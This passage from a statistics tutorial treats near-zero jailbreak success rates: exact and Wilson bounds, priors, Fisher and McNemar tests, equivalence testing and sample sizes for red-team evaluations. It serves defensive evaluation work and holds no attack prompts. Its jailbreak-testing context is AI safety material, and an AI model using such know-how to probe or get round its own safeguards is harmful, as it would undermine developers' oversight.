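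The Wilson method is less suitable for a one-sided bound when no attacks succeed. A one-sided 95% calculation replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and gives an upper limit of 2.63% for 0 of 100. If the true rate were 2.63%, 6.9% of such tests would produce no successes, more than the intended 5%. The exact bound is just as easy to calculate and doesn't have this error.

### One success and three successes

The one-sided exact upper bound for model A is 2.95%, and it would have been 4.66% if one attempt had succeeded. For model B, with three successes in 100 attempts, the bound is 7.57%. The two-sided intervals are as follows.

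| Method | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | −0.95% to 2.95% | −0.34% to 6.34% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.03% to 5.45% | 0.62% to 8.52% |
| Wilson | 0.18% to 5.45% | 1.03% to 8.45% |
| Uniform prior | 0.24% to 5.39% | 1.09% to 8.44% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.11% to 4.58% | 0.85% to 7.79% |

The exact upper bound is a much steadier summary of a near-zero result than a rate ratio. One extra success raises the bound by about 1.7 percentage points but changes the ratio from infinite to finite. The textbook interval still performs badly with one or three successes, giving upper limits that are too low and lower limits that are negative.

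The relative differences between the other methods' upper limits shrink as successes accumulate. The Jeffreys limit is 31% below the uniform-prior limit with no successes, 15% below it with one, and 8% below it with three. The lower limits differ more. For B they range from 0.62% to 1.09%, so whether the interval supports a claim that B's rate is at least 1% depends on the method.

Brown and colleagues also recommend a fifth method, the Agresti-Coull interval, for more than 40 attempts, because it is simple and gives results very similar to the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals in larger samples. At the 95% level, it adds two successes and two failures, then applies the textbook formula. The results are no longer similar when no attempt succeeds. For 0 of 100, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.6%, and its upper limit is nearly twice the Jeffreys limit.

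### Simulations on benchmark-sized samples

Bowyer and colleagues tested several of these methods by simulating evaluations in which they knew the true rate. In their experiment on independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method captured the true rate. Repeating the experiment five times with different random seeds hardly changed the results.

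At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples each. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to their stated coverage, while Clopper-Pearson intervals covered the true rate more often than required. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width normal intervals in real data, for some models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

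The 92.5% figure overstates how well the normal interval works for jailbreak tests. Only about one in a hundred of the simulated rates would have been below 1%, and the average includes many rates near 50%, where the normal approximation is much better. The experiment also favours the uniform-prior interval, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved with more data. Even the distribution with the lowest rates was centred on about 17%.

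Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods for evalstats, a package that chooses a statistical method automatically. For pass/fail data, he simulated 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. He reported the average coverage and the worst coverage in any combination.

| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage | Average width |
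|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Textbook normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |
| Bayesian, for independent data | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points |

The 16.6% figure probably comes from a very small sample with an extreme true rate. With ten attempts and a true rate of 2%, 82% of tests produce no successes, so a method whose interval has zero width when there are no successes covers the true rate at most 18% of the time. The same conditions would explain the Bayesian method's worst case. With a uniform prior, one success in ten gives a lower limit of about 2.3%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. Coverage is then about 82%, but the misses place the interval too high. The bootstrap's misses are more dangerous in a safety test because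 its interval contains only zero when the true rate is higher.

The bootstrap's coverage improves as samples grow, but still averages only 91.4% at 100 items. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, average coverage was 91.0% for the bootstrap and 95.8% for Wilson. He advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson for pass/fail data. Jeffreys scored slightly better than Wilson on a measure that combines interval width with a penalty for missing the true value, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency with the rest of the package.

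### Is the normal method good enough for large tests?

Miller (2024) recommended normal-theory standard errors for language model evaluations. According to Bowyer and colleagues, he stressed that the approach adapts easily to more complicated designs, such as tests with groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works well with thousands of questions, but argue that evaluators should use better methods by default. These methods take little more effort, perform no worse in large samples, and don't require the evaluator to judge whether a sample is large enough.

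When success rates are near zero, the normal interval may be unreliable even with thousands of questions. The number of successes is a better guide to its reliability than the number of questions. With 10,000 independent attempts and a true rate of 0.01%, the expected number of successes is one, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate about 63% of the time. Coverage is the same with 100 attempts and a true rate of 1%. Bowyer and colleagues warn against the method in the title of their paper for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", although they say they chose this wording to avoid implying a fixed threshold.

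### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Clopper-Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage at every true rate, provided the attempts are independent, but they were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals in Arawjo's simulations. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, whose coverage is closer to 95% on average but can fall below it at particular rates.

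The binomial formula gives the exact coverage of each method for 100 attempts.

| True rate | Textbook normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 91.0% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 63% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 3% | 80% | 96.9% | 98.9% |

Wilson's coverage drops further between the true rates in the first two rows, to about 84% at a true rate just below 0.18%. One success puts the interval's lower limit at 0.18%, so any test with at least one success gives an interval that lies above the true rate. Brown and colleagues describe similar sharp drops very close to 0% and 100%, and propose modified versions of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals to correct them.

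All of Wilson's misses in this table come from lower limits that are too high. They would matter to someone trying to prove that a model's failure rate is at least a certain value, but they don't weaken a claim that the rate is low. Clopper-Pearson's coverage is high because its upper limit with 100 attempts is never below 3.62%, so it can't be too low when the true rate is smaller than that.

At 0 successes in 100 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly narrower than the Wilson interval, with an upper limit of 3.62% against 3.70%. The usual complaint that Clopper-Pearson is too wide therefore matters little when there are no successes, and a tester reporting an upper bound on a near-zero rate loses little by using an exact method. Wilson is narrower mainly when a test has more successes.

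### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian interval depends on the prior as well as the data, and the prior has the most influence when there are no successes. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both supposed to add little information, yet they give upper limits of 3.59% and 2.47% for model A. The posterior means differ proportionally more, at 0.98% with the uniform prior and 0.50% with the Jeffreys prior.

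Winkler and colleagues examined this problem using the contrast agent, varying *a* in a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior between 0 and 1, a range that includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors. After 167 patients without a reaction, the one-sided 95% limit was 1.8% with the uniform prior, but it approached zero as *a* approached zero. With ten patients, the limit ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on *a*. They concluded that an analysis can't be called objective when standard "noninformative" priors give such different results. They also objected that every such prior assigns a 50% chance to rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious reaction to a contrast agent.

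They proposed basing the prior on what the analyst already knows. They supposed that the new agent's risk had an expected value of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these two judgements. After the 167 patients, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a uniform prior for evaluations because a more specific one can be arbitrary or hard to justify, and can bias the result.

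The two judgements behind the contrast-agent prior sound moderate, but the fitted prior gives about a 66% chance that the risk is below one in a million before any patient has received the agent. Much of the reassurance in the final limit therefore comes from the prior. A developer could produce an equally low limit for a new model by assuming that it resembles earlier, robust models, even though the test is meant to measure the model's resistance to new attacks. An informative prior can still be reasonable, but readers need to see both the prior and the limit that a uniform prior or an exact method would have given.

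Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter had the first positive result in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate was no more than 3/13,000. Using that bound to calculate the chance that she had the disorder gave about 2%, lower than the 5% or so given by their best estimate of the false-positive rate. Jailbreak testers could make the same mistake when measuring a defence. If 100 attacks on the undefended model all failed, using the upper bound of 2.95% as its attack success rate would exaggerate how much the defence had helped.

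## Testing whether two near-zero rates differ

The third claim about the running example is that model A is better than model B. Chance affected both counts, so a test of this claim has to allow for uncertainty in both rates.

### Why comparing two intervals by eye fails

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. Arawjo lists this as a common practice in AI evaluation and notes that it "does not answer the question" of which model is really best.

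The overlap rule requires too large a gap. Suppose two observed rates have the same standard error, SE. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 SE apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is √2 × SE, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 SE is enough for significance at the 5% level. The rule is also too strict near zero. If none of 100 attempts succeeds against A and six of 100 succeed against B, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0% to 3.6% and 2.2% to 12.6%. These overlap, but a test of the difference finds it significant. The intervals don't stop overlapping until B has nine successes.

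Comparing one model's observed rate with the other's interval causes the opposite error. In the running example, B's observed rate of 3% is just above A's upper bound of 2.95%, and B's Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.62% to 8.52% excludes A's observed rate of zero. Both comparisons suggest a real difference, but each leaves out the uncertainty in one of the rates.

### Fisher's exact test

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two true rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

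Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, takes the total number of successes as given and asks how they would split between the models by chance. In the running example, three of the 200 attempts succeeded. If the models are equally robust, any three of the 200 attempts are as likely as any other three to be the successful ones. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three attempts from 200, and 161,700 of them use only B's 100 attempts, so

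P(all three against B) = 161,700 / 1,313,400 = 0.123

A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. The chance that all three successful attacks are against A is also 0.123, so the two-sided p-value is 0.246. If two models are equally robust and three attacks succeed in total, all three will be against the same model about one time in four.

If no attacks succeed against A, the p-value is 0.059 with five successes against B and 0.029 with six. The difference is therefore significant only if at least six attacks succeed against B.

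When both success rates are near zero, the number of requests hardly affects the p-value for a given number of successes. If A and B are equally robust and receive the same number of requests, each success is about equally likely to come from either one, so the p-value for k successes all on one side is about 2 × (1/2)^k. A result of 0 of 1,000 against 3 of 1,000 has a p-value of 0.250, almost the same as 0 of 100 against 3 of 100.

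A one-sided test halves these p-values, so five successes would be enough. As with one-sided bounds, testers must choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, and they must then ignore any result in B's favour.

### Boschloo's test and the mid-p correction

Fisher's test is very conservative when successes are rare. Five or fewer total successes can't produce a significant result, however they are divided between the models, so most tests of two robust models can't find a significant difference. If both models have a true rate of 1% and are attacked 100 times each, the test gives a false positive about 0.04% of the time, far below the 5% that the significance threshold allows. The test is also more likely to miss real differences as a result.

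Unconditional exact tests avoid some of this caution by letting the total number of successes vary. R. D. Boschloo proposed one in 1970. It works as follows:

1. Calculate Fisher's p-value for every possible pair of counts, and collect the pairs whose p-value is no larger than that of the observed result.
2. Assume that both models have some common true rate, and use the binomial formula to add up the probabilities of the collected pairs.
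3. Repeat this for every common rate from 0% to 100%, and take the largest sum as the new p-value.

Boschloo's p-value can't be larger than Fisher's. Fisher's test limits the false-positive rate separately for each total number of successful attacks, while Boschloo's averages over the totals that could have occurred, including many for which the rate is well below the limit. For 0 of 100 against 5 of 100, the average is low enough to bring the p-value below 0.05. The result for A and B remains far from significant.

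The mid-p correction is simpler. It subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the one-sided p-value before doubling it. For 0 against 5, this lowers Fisher's p-value from 0.059 to 0.030. The corrected test no longer guarantees an error rate below 5%, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports that the rate exceeds 5% only rarely and slightly, and that the test has excellent power.

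### When both models face the same requests

Fisher's and Boschloo's tests assume that the two sets of results are independent. In the running example, A and B faced the same 100 requests, so their results are paired. Only requests on which one model resisted the attack and the other failed can help show which model is more robust.

McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the models have equal true rates, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. With m disagreements, s of them in the less common direction, the exact two-sided p-value is

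p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] / 2^m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m disagreements. In the running example, all three disagreements went against B, so p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. Five disagreements in one direction give 0.0625, and six give 0.031.

| Successes against A and B | Fisher | Exact McNemar | McNemar mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
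| 0 and 4 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

When no attack succeeds against model A, every success against model B is a disagreement, so pairing the results by request barely changes the p-value. Pairing can matter a lot when some attacks succeed against each model. Suppose attacks succeed on four of 100 requests against A and on ten of the same 100 against B. McNemar's p-value, unlike Fisher's, depends on how many of A's four requests are also among B's ten.

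| Succeeded against both | Only against A | Only against B | Fisher | Exact McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

A reader can't distinguish these cases using only the two success rates. To allow a paired test, a paper must publish its results for each request, or at least the number of disagreements in each direction.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. They calculated false-positive rates at the 5% level for 9,595 combinations of sample size, true rate and correlation, with 10 to 100 pairs each. The exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p version's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although the method doesn't guarantee that limit. The ordinary large-sample version exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by more than 0.4 percentage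 points. An unconditional exact test did about as well as mid-p but is much harder to calculate.

In a study of 21 children who had stem cell transplants, one had overreactive airways only before the transplant and seven only afterwards. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039, so the choice of version decides whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. Arawjo recommends mid-p for pass/fail results on shared test items. Testers should choose the version before seeing the results, because the same problem arises with jailbreaks. If five prompts succeed only against the first model and none succeed only against the second, the difference is significant with mid-p but not with the exact test.

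Some researchers use unpaired tests on paired data. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) used 100 jailbreak prompts to audit six defences on six models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They compared success rates with a chi-square test, a large-sample alternative to Fisher's test, and acknowledged that this test treated the prompts as independent and unpaired. Where the same prompts had been run with and without a defence, McNemar's test could have used the pairing. Because some prompts tend to succeed in both conditions, an unpaired test will usually miss some real differences.

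The chi-square approximation is also unreliable when successes are rare. For 0 successes in 100 attempts against 4 in 100, it gives a p-value of 0.043, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.121. Pratap and colleagues avoided the normal approximation for single rates, using Wilson intervals because several of their rates were near 0% or 100%.

### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. The textbook interval for a difference adds the squared standard errors of the two rates. In the running example, A's estimated standard error is zero, so the result is the same as B's textbook interval, −0.3 to 6.3 percentage points, as if the testers knew A's true rate exactly.

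Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval, published in 1998, replaces the standard errors with the distances from each observed rate to its Wilson limits. Write l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits. The interval for B's rate minus A's has the limits

lower = (p̂B − p̂A) − √( (p̂B − lB)² + (uA − p̂A)² )

upper = (p̂B − p̂A) + √( (uB − p̂B)² + (p̂A − lA)² )

The lower limit combines the possibilities that B's true rate is lower than observed and that A's is higher. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 3.70% for A and 1.03% to 8.45% for B, so

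lower = 3 − √(1.97² + 3.70²) = −1.2 points

upper = 3 + √(5.45² + 0²) = 8.5 points

The data are therefore consistent with B's true rate being anywhere from 1.2 points below A's to 8.5 points above it. Bowyer and colleagues say Newcombe's method is better than the textbook interval but harder to implement. However, the formula needs only the four Wilson limits and can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

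The formula assumes independent tests. For paired results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying a normal approximation. For A and B, this gives an interval of −1.3 to 7.2 points. In his simulations with 15 to 100 items, its coverage was at least 90% in every setting. A competing method gave narrower intervals on average, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case.

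### An interval for the ratio

When A has no successes, the ratio of B's rate to A's has no finite estimate, but it still has a lower limit. A score interval finds it by testing one candidate ratio at a time. For each candidate θ, it finds the true rates p̃A and p̃B that fit the data best while keeping p̃B equal to θ × p̃A. It then keeps θ if the observed counts are close enough to the counts that those rates predict:

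(kA − nA p̃A)² / [nA p̃A (1 − p̃A)] + (kB − nB p̃B)² / [nB p̃B (1 − p̃B)] ≤ 1.96²

For low rates and equal test sizes, the left side simplifies to about kB/θ when A has no successes. The lower limit is roughly kB/3.84, which is 0.78 when B has three successes, compared with 0.79 from the full calculation. There is no upper limit, because kB/θ shrinks as θ grows, so the method never rejects any ratio above the lower limit. A's true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, which would make the ratio arbitrarily large.

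The score interval relies on a normal approximation, so an exact calculation is a useful check. If B's true attack success rate is θ times A's and both rates are low, each successful attack has a probability of about θ/(1 + θ) of being against B. Setting the probability that all three successful attacks are against B to 2.5% gives a lower limit of 0.41 for θ.

| Successes against A and B (of 100 each) | Difference, B minus A | Ratio, B to A (score) | Ratio, B to A (exact) |
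|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | −1.2 to 8.5 points | 0.79 to infinity | 0.41 to infinity |
| 0 and 5 | 0.3 to 11.2 points | 1.3 to infinity | 0.92 to infinity |
| 0 and 6 | 1.1 to 12.5 points | 1.6 to infinity | 1.2 to infinity |

With 0 successful attacks against A and 5 against B, Newcombe's interval and the score interval suggest that B is worse, but the exact ratio interval includes 1, consistent with Fisher's p-value of 0.059. With 6 successes against B, all the methods suggest that B is worse, but the data support only the claim that attacks succeed against B at least 1.2 or 1.6 times as often as against A, depending on the interval. This is far too little to establish a tenfold difference.

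### The Bayesian alternative and its simulations

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two models, with the same sample sizes and uniformly drawn true rates as in their single-model experiment. In small samples, the textbook interval for the difference contained the true difference much less often than it should have. Intervals from Fisher's test, calculated for the odds ratio, contained the true value at least as often as they should have but were too wide. With three questions, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide, compared with 1.9% with 100 questions.

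Their Bayesian alternative had close to the intended coverage at every sample size, for both the difference and the odds ratio. It puts a uniform prior on each model's attack success rate, draws 2,000 values from each posterior distribution, and subtracts one set from the other. The middle 95% of the differences is the credible interval, which is about −0.9 to 7.7 percentage points for the running example.

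The same draws also give a 94% posterior probability that B's true rate is higher than A's. This sounds much more convincing than a p-value of 0.25 from the same data, but the two numbers measure different things, and the 94% also depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior it is about 97%. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that connects the Bayesian method to Fisher's test. In the running example, her priors amount to giving A one imaginary success and B one imaginary failure. The probability that B's rate is higher then falls to 87.7%, and the remaining 12.3% is exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value.

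Bowyer and colleagues simulated correlated results from two models answering the same questions, and again found that the non-Bayesian methods they tried had poor coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation, or the unpaired version as a simpler substitute. Arawjo tested the paired Bayesian method against more competitors and preferred Bonett-Price, which had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. He also found that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items.

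Bowyer and colleagues drew their rates uniformly here too, so both were below 5% in only about one in 400 draws. Their results therefore provide little evidence about comparisons between near-zero rates.

### No significant difference does not mean equal robustness

The p-value of 0.25 doesn't show that A and B differ, but it doesn't show that they are equally robust either. Newcombe's interval allows B's true attack success rate to be as much as 8.5 points higher than A's. If 100 attacks on each model all fail, every test gives a p-value of 1, but Newcombe's interval still allows a difference of up to 3.7 points in either direction.

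To support a claim of equal robustness, testers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, but a 95% interval is safer here because one-sided Wilson limits are slightly too low when there are no successes. With the 95% interval, two results of 0 successes in 100 attempts support equivalence only if the margin is above 3.7 percentage points.

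A non-inferiority test considers only one direction, such as whether a cheaper model, B, is not much easier to jailbreak than the current model, A. B passes if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its attack success rate minus A's is below a chosen margin. With 0 successes in 100 attempts against A and 3 in 100 against B, the upper limit is 8.5 points, so B would fail with any margin that makes sense for rates of a few percent. With 0 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9 points, so B would pass with a margin of one point. Fisher's p-value is about 0.25 in both cases, so a non-significant p-value is little evidence of equivalence.

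A margin of one percentage point can still be too wide. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would be within one point of a model with a true rate of 0.01%, but attacks would succeed against it 90 times as often. Testers could instead set the margin as a ratio, such as requiring B's rate to be less than twice A's. If no attacks on A succeed, however, the test can't show that B meets this requirement, because the results put no upper limit on the ratio.

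It is easier to show that A is not much worse than B. With 0 successful attacks against A and 3 against B, the exact method gives a one-sided 95% upper limit for A's rate of about 1.7 times B's. This is enough to show that A is less than twice as easy to jailbreak as B, though not that A is better. The altered-count method described earlier gave a limit of 2.2 because it deliberately weakened the result.

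### Many models and many attacks

Papers rarely compare just two models on one attack. Consider a table of ten models and five attacks, with 100 requests in each cell, and suppose every attack has a true success rate of 1% against every model. If the cells are independent, there is a 55% chance that, for any one attack, at least one model has no successful attacks while another has three or more. There is a 98% chance that the table contains at least one such contrast, which would be at least as lopsided as the result for A and B even though all ten models are equally robust.

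The table allows 45 comparisons between pairs of models for each attack, or 225 in total. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/225, or about 0.0002. With Fisher's test, if an attack never succeeded against one model, it would have to succeed at least 13 times against the other for the difference to be significant. Without the correction, six successes would be enough. If the testers had chosen a single comparison in advance, they would not need to correct for the other 224.

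Arawjo considers the Bonferroni correction too strict when models are tested on the same items, because the models' results are correlated. His package uses methods that gain statistical power by testing the comparisons in sequence. One of these, the Romano-Wolf procedure, estimates the correlations by resampling the data. He recommends it only for 30 or more items, but it may need more when attack success rates are near zero, because a resample often contains no successful attacks.

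Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across the 30 combinations of model and defence in their main table. They said so, and called their highlighting of cells above the undefended rate descriptive. This is a reasonable way to present a large table, provided readers don't treat each highlighted cell as an established effect.

### A reanalysis of published results

The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmless requests, mentioned earlier, comes from an appendix by Beyer and colleagues, who used public datasets to test OpenAI's claim about both harmful and harmless requests. The counts are estimates from the published chart.

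| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests resisted, automated judge (of 313) | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests answered (of 250) | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests resisted, human labels (of 313) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The claim depends on the results for both jailbreak resistance and harmless requests, and the result for harmless requests is not significant. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the public datasets alone could not support the claim. When human labels replaced the automated judge, the difference in jailbreak resistance was not significant either.

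The comparison used an unpaired test, although both models had answered the same requests. On the harmless requests, o1 failed 18 times and Claude 28 times. If Claude failed on all 18 requests that o1 failed on, their results differed on only ten requests, all in o1's favour, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.002. If they had no failures in common, it is about 0.18. The totals don't show how many failures the models shared, so the public results for harmless requests might have been significant in a paired test. The automated judge's result on jailbreaks is more reliable, because its paired p-value would be about 0.01 even with no shared failures.

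## How many attempts a near-zero claim needs

One hundred requests are too few to show that model A's true attack success rate is below 1%, to estimate that rate, or to show that it is lower than model B's. Each of these aims needs a different number of attempts.

The sample sizes below assume independent attempts, as when testers draw a new request at random for each one. Repeated attempts on the same request provide less information, so a test that uses them needs more attempts.

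### Showing that a rate is below a threshold

Suppose testers want to show with 95% confidence that a model's true rate is below some threshold p. The simplest plan is to make n attempts and pass the model only if none succeeds. Solving the equation for the exact upper bound, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for n instead of p gives the number of attempts they need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 independent attempts with no successes (2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 3/p, where p is the threshold. A threshold ten times lower needs about ten times as many attempts.

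Testers can also decide in advance to allow a few successes. They then need enough attempts that a model at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of producing so few. Allowing one success raises the number of attempts needed from about 3/p to about 4.74/p, where p is the threshold success rate.

| Successes allowed | Attempts to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes the 1% test |
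|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 16,959 | 169,619 | 77% |

The last column shows why testers might want a larger test. A model with a true rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but an average of 1.5 out of 299 attacks on it succeed, so it fails the zero-success test 78% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1% fails 26% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 0.017%, almost 60 times lower than the 1% threshold.

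A test's power is its chance of detecting something true, such as a rate that really is below 1%. Researchers often aim for 80% power. If a test allows up to 12 successes in 1,941 attempts, a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 82% of the time, while a model at exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. This test needs six and a half times as many attempts as the zero-success test, so it makes sense only if the testers expect the rate to be fairly close to the threshold.

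Most jailbreak sets are too small to support claims at the lower thresholds. If testers make one attempt on each of AdvBench's 520 requests and all of them fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 0.57%.

### Estimating the rate

An attack success rate known to be below 1% could still be 0.9% or 0.001%. To estimate it, testers need to see successful attacks, because the relative standard error after k successes is about 1/√k. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.96/√k times the rate. If the true rate is p, seeing k successes takes k/p attempts on average.

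| Margin of error, relative to the rate | Successes needed | Attempts if the rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 16 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 38,400 | 384,000 | 3,840,000 |

Testers can't choose a row and read off the number of attempts, because the right row depends on the rate they are trying to estimate. One solution, which Haldane proposed in 1945, is to keep testing until a fixed number of attacks, r, have succeeded. The relative standard error is then about 1/√r, whatever the rate is.

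If testers continue until they reach r successes, dividing r by the total number of attempts N overestimates the success rate on average, because the test always ends on a success. The bias is largest when testers stop at the first success. If the true rate is 1%, that estimate averages about 4.7%. With ten successes, the estimate averages about 11% above the true rate. Using (r − 1)/(N − 1) removes the bias for any r above one.

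A test that stops only after r successes could run indefinitely on a very robust model, so testers also need to set a maximum number of attempts. If they reach it with fewer than r successes, they can report the ordinary exact upper bound for the number of successes they saw.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Stopping after a fixed number of successes is safe because the testers choose the rule in advance and the calculation accounts for it. Testers who stop because they like the result so far will report rates that are too low.

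Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 1%. A developer makes 100 attempts and, if none succeeds, stops and publishes a rate of 0%. Otherwise the developer makes another 100 and publishes the rate over all 200. The published rate averages 0.82%, and it is zero 37% of the time. If the developer always made 200 attempts, the average would be 1% and the rate would be zero only 13% of the time.

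Extending a failed test causes the same problem. Testers might plan 299 attempts, see one success, and continue to 473 because the table above allows one success in 473 attempts. Each test alone has a false-pass rate of at most 5%, but a model with a true rate of 1% now has two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time. If the testers could extend the test without limit, checking the ordinary bound after every attempt, the model would eventually pass.

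Sequential tests let testers check the results as often as they like. Abraham Wald developed the best-known kind. After each attempt, testers could calculate how many times more probable the results so far are at a true rate of 0.1% than at 1%, and pass the model once this ratio reaches 20. A model with a true rate of 1% or more has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever passing. Each failed attack multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each successful one divides it by ten. A model with no successes therefore passes after 332 attempts, only 11% more than the fixed test needs, and one success delays this to 587. Testers also need a rule for when to stop testing a model that hasn't passed.

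### Telling two models apart

For a comparison, testers need to choose the smallest difference they want to detect. Suppose they make n attempts on each model, using separate samples of requests. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

SE = √( [pA (1 − pA) + pB (1 − pB)] / n )

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds the difference significant if it is larger than about 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. Setting pB − pA equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

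n = 2.80² × [pA (1 − pA) + pB (1 − pB)] / (pB − pA)²

| True rates | Attempts per model | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | about 1,060 | 1.1 and 10.6 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 | 23.5 and 47 |
| 0.2% and 0.5% | about 6,100 | 12.2 and 30.5 |

When attack success rates are low, the expected number of successes against the weaker model needed to tell two models apart depends almost entirely on the ratio of their rates. It is about 11 for a tenfold ratio and about 47 for a twofold one. Halving both rates leaves the ratio unchanged, so it doubles the number of attempts needed.

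The formula relies on the normal approximation, which may be inaccurate when one model is expected to have a single success. Adding up the probabilities of every pair of success counts that would be significant under Fisher's exact test gives the exact power. For the three comparisons in the table, it is between 77% and 79%, slightly below the formula's 80% target. Reaching 80% would take roughly 3% to 8% more attempts. The mid-p version of the test would need fewer attempts, as would a paired test on shared requests if the same requests tend to succeed against both models.

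Even if model A can never be jailbroken, it takes a large test to show that it is more robust than model B. If no attempts succeed against A, at least six must succeed against B for Fisher's test to give a significant result. If B's true rate is 1%, testers have to make about 790 attempts on each model for an 80% chance of at least six successes against B. In the running example, even if the true rates had been 0% and 3%, the test with 100 requests would have had only an 8% chance of a significant result. With about 260 requests, the chance would have been 80%.

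### Importance sampling

Testing thousands of requests may take too much compute when each one needs its own search for a jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues calculate that PAIR, one of the less compute-intensive automated attacks, can take 60,000 forward passes through language models for each request. At that rate, supporting a claim that the attack success rate is below 0.1% with zero observed successes would take about 180 million forward passes.

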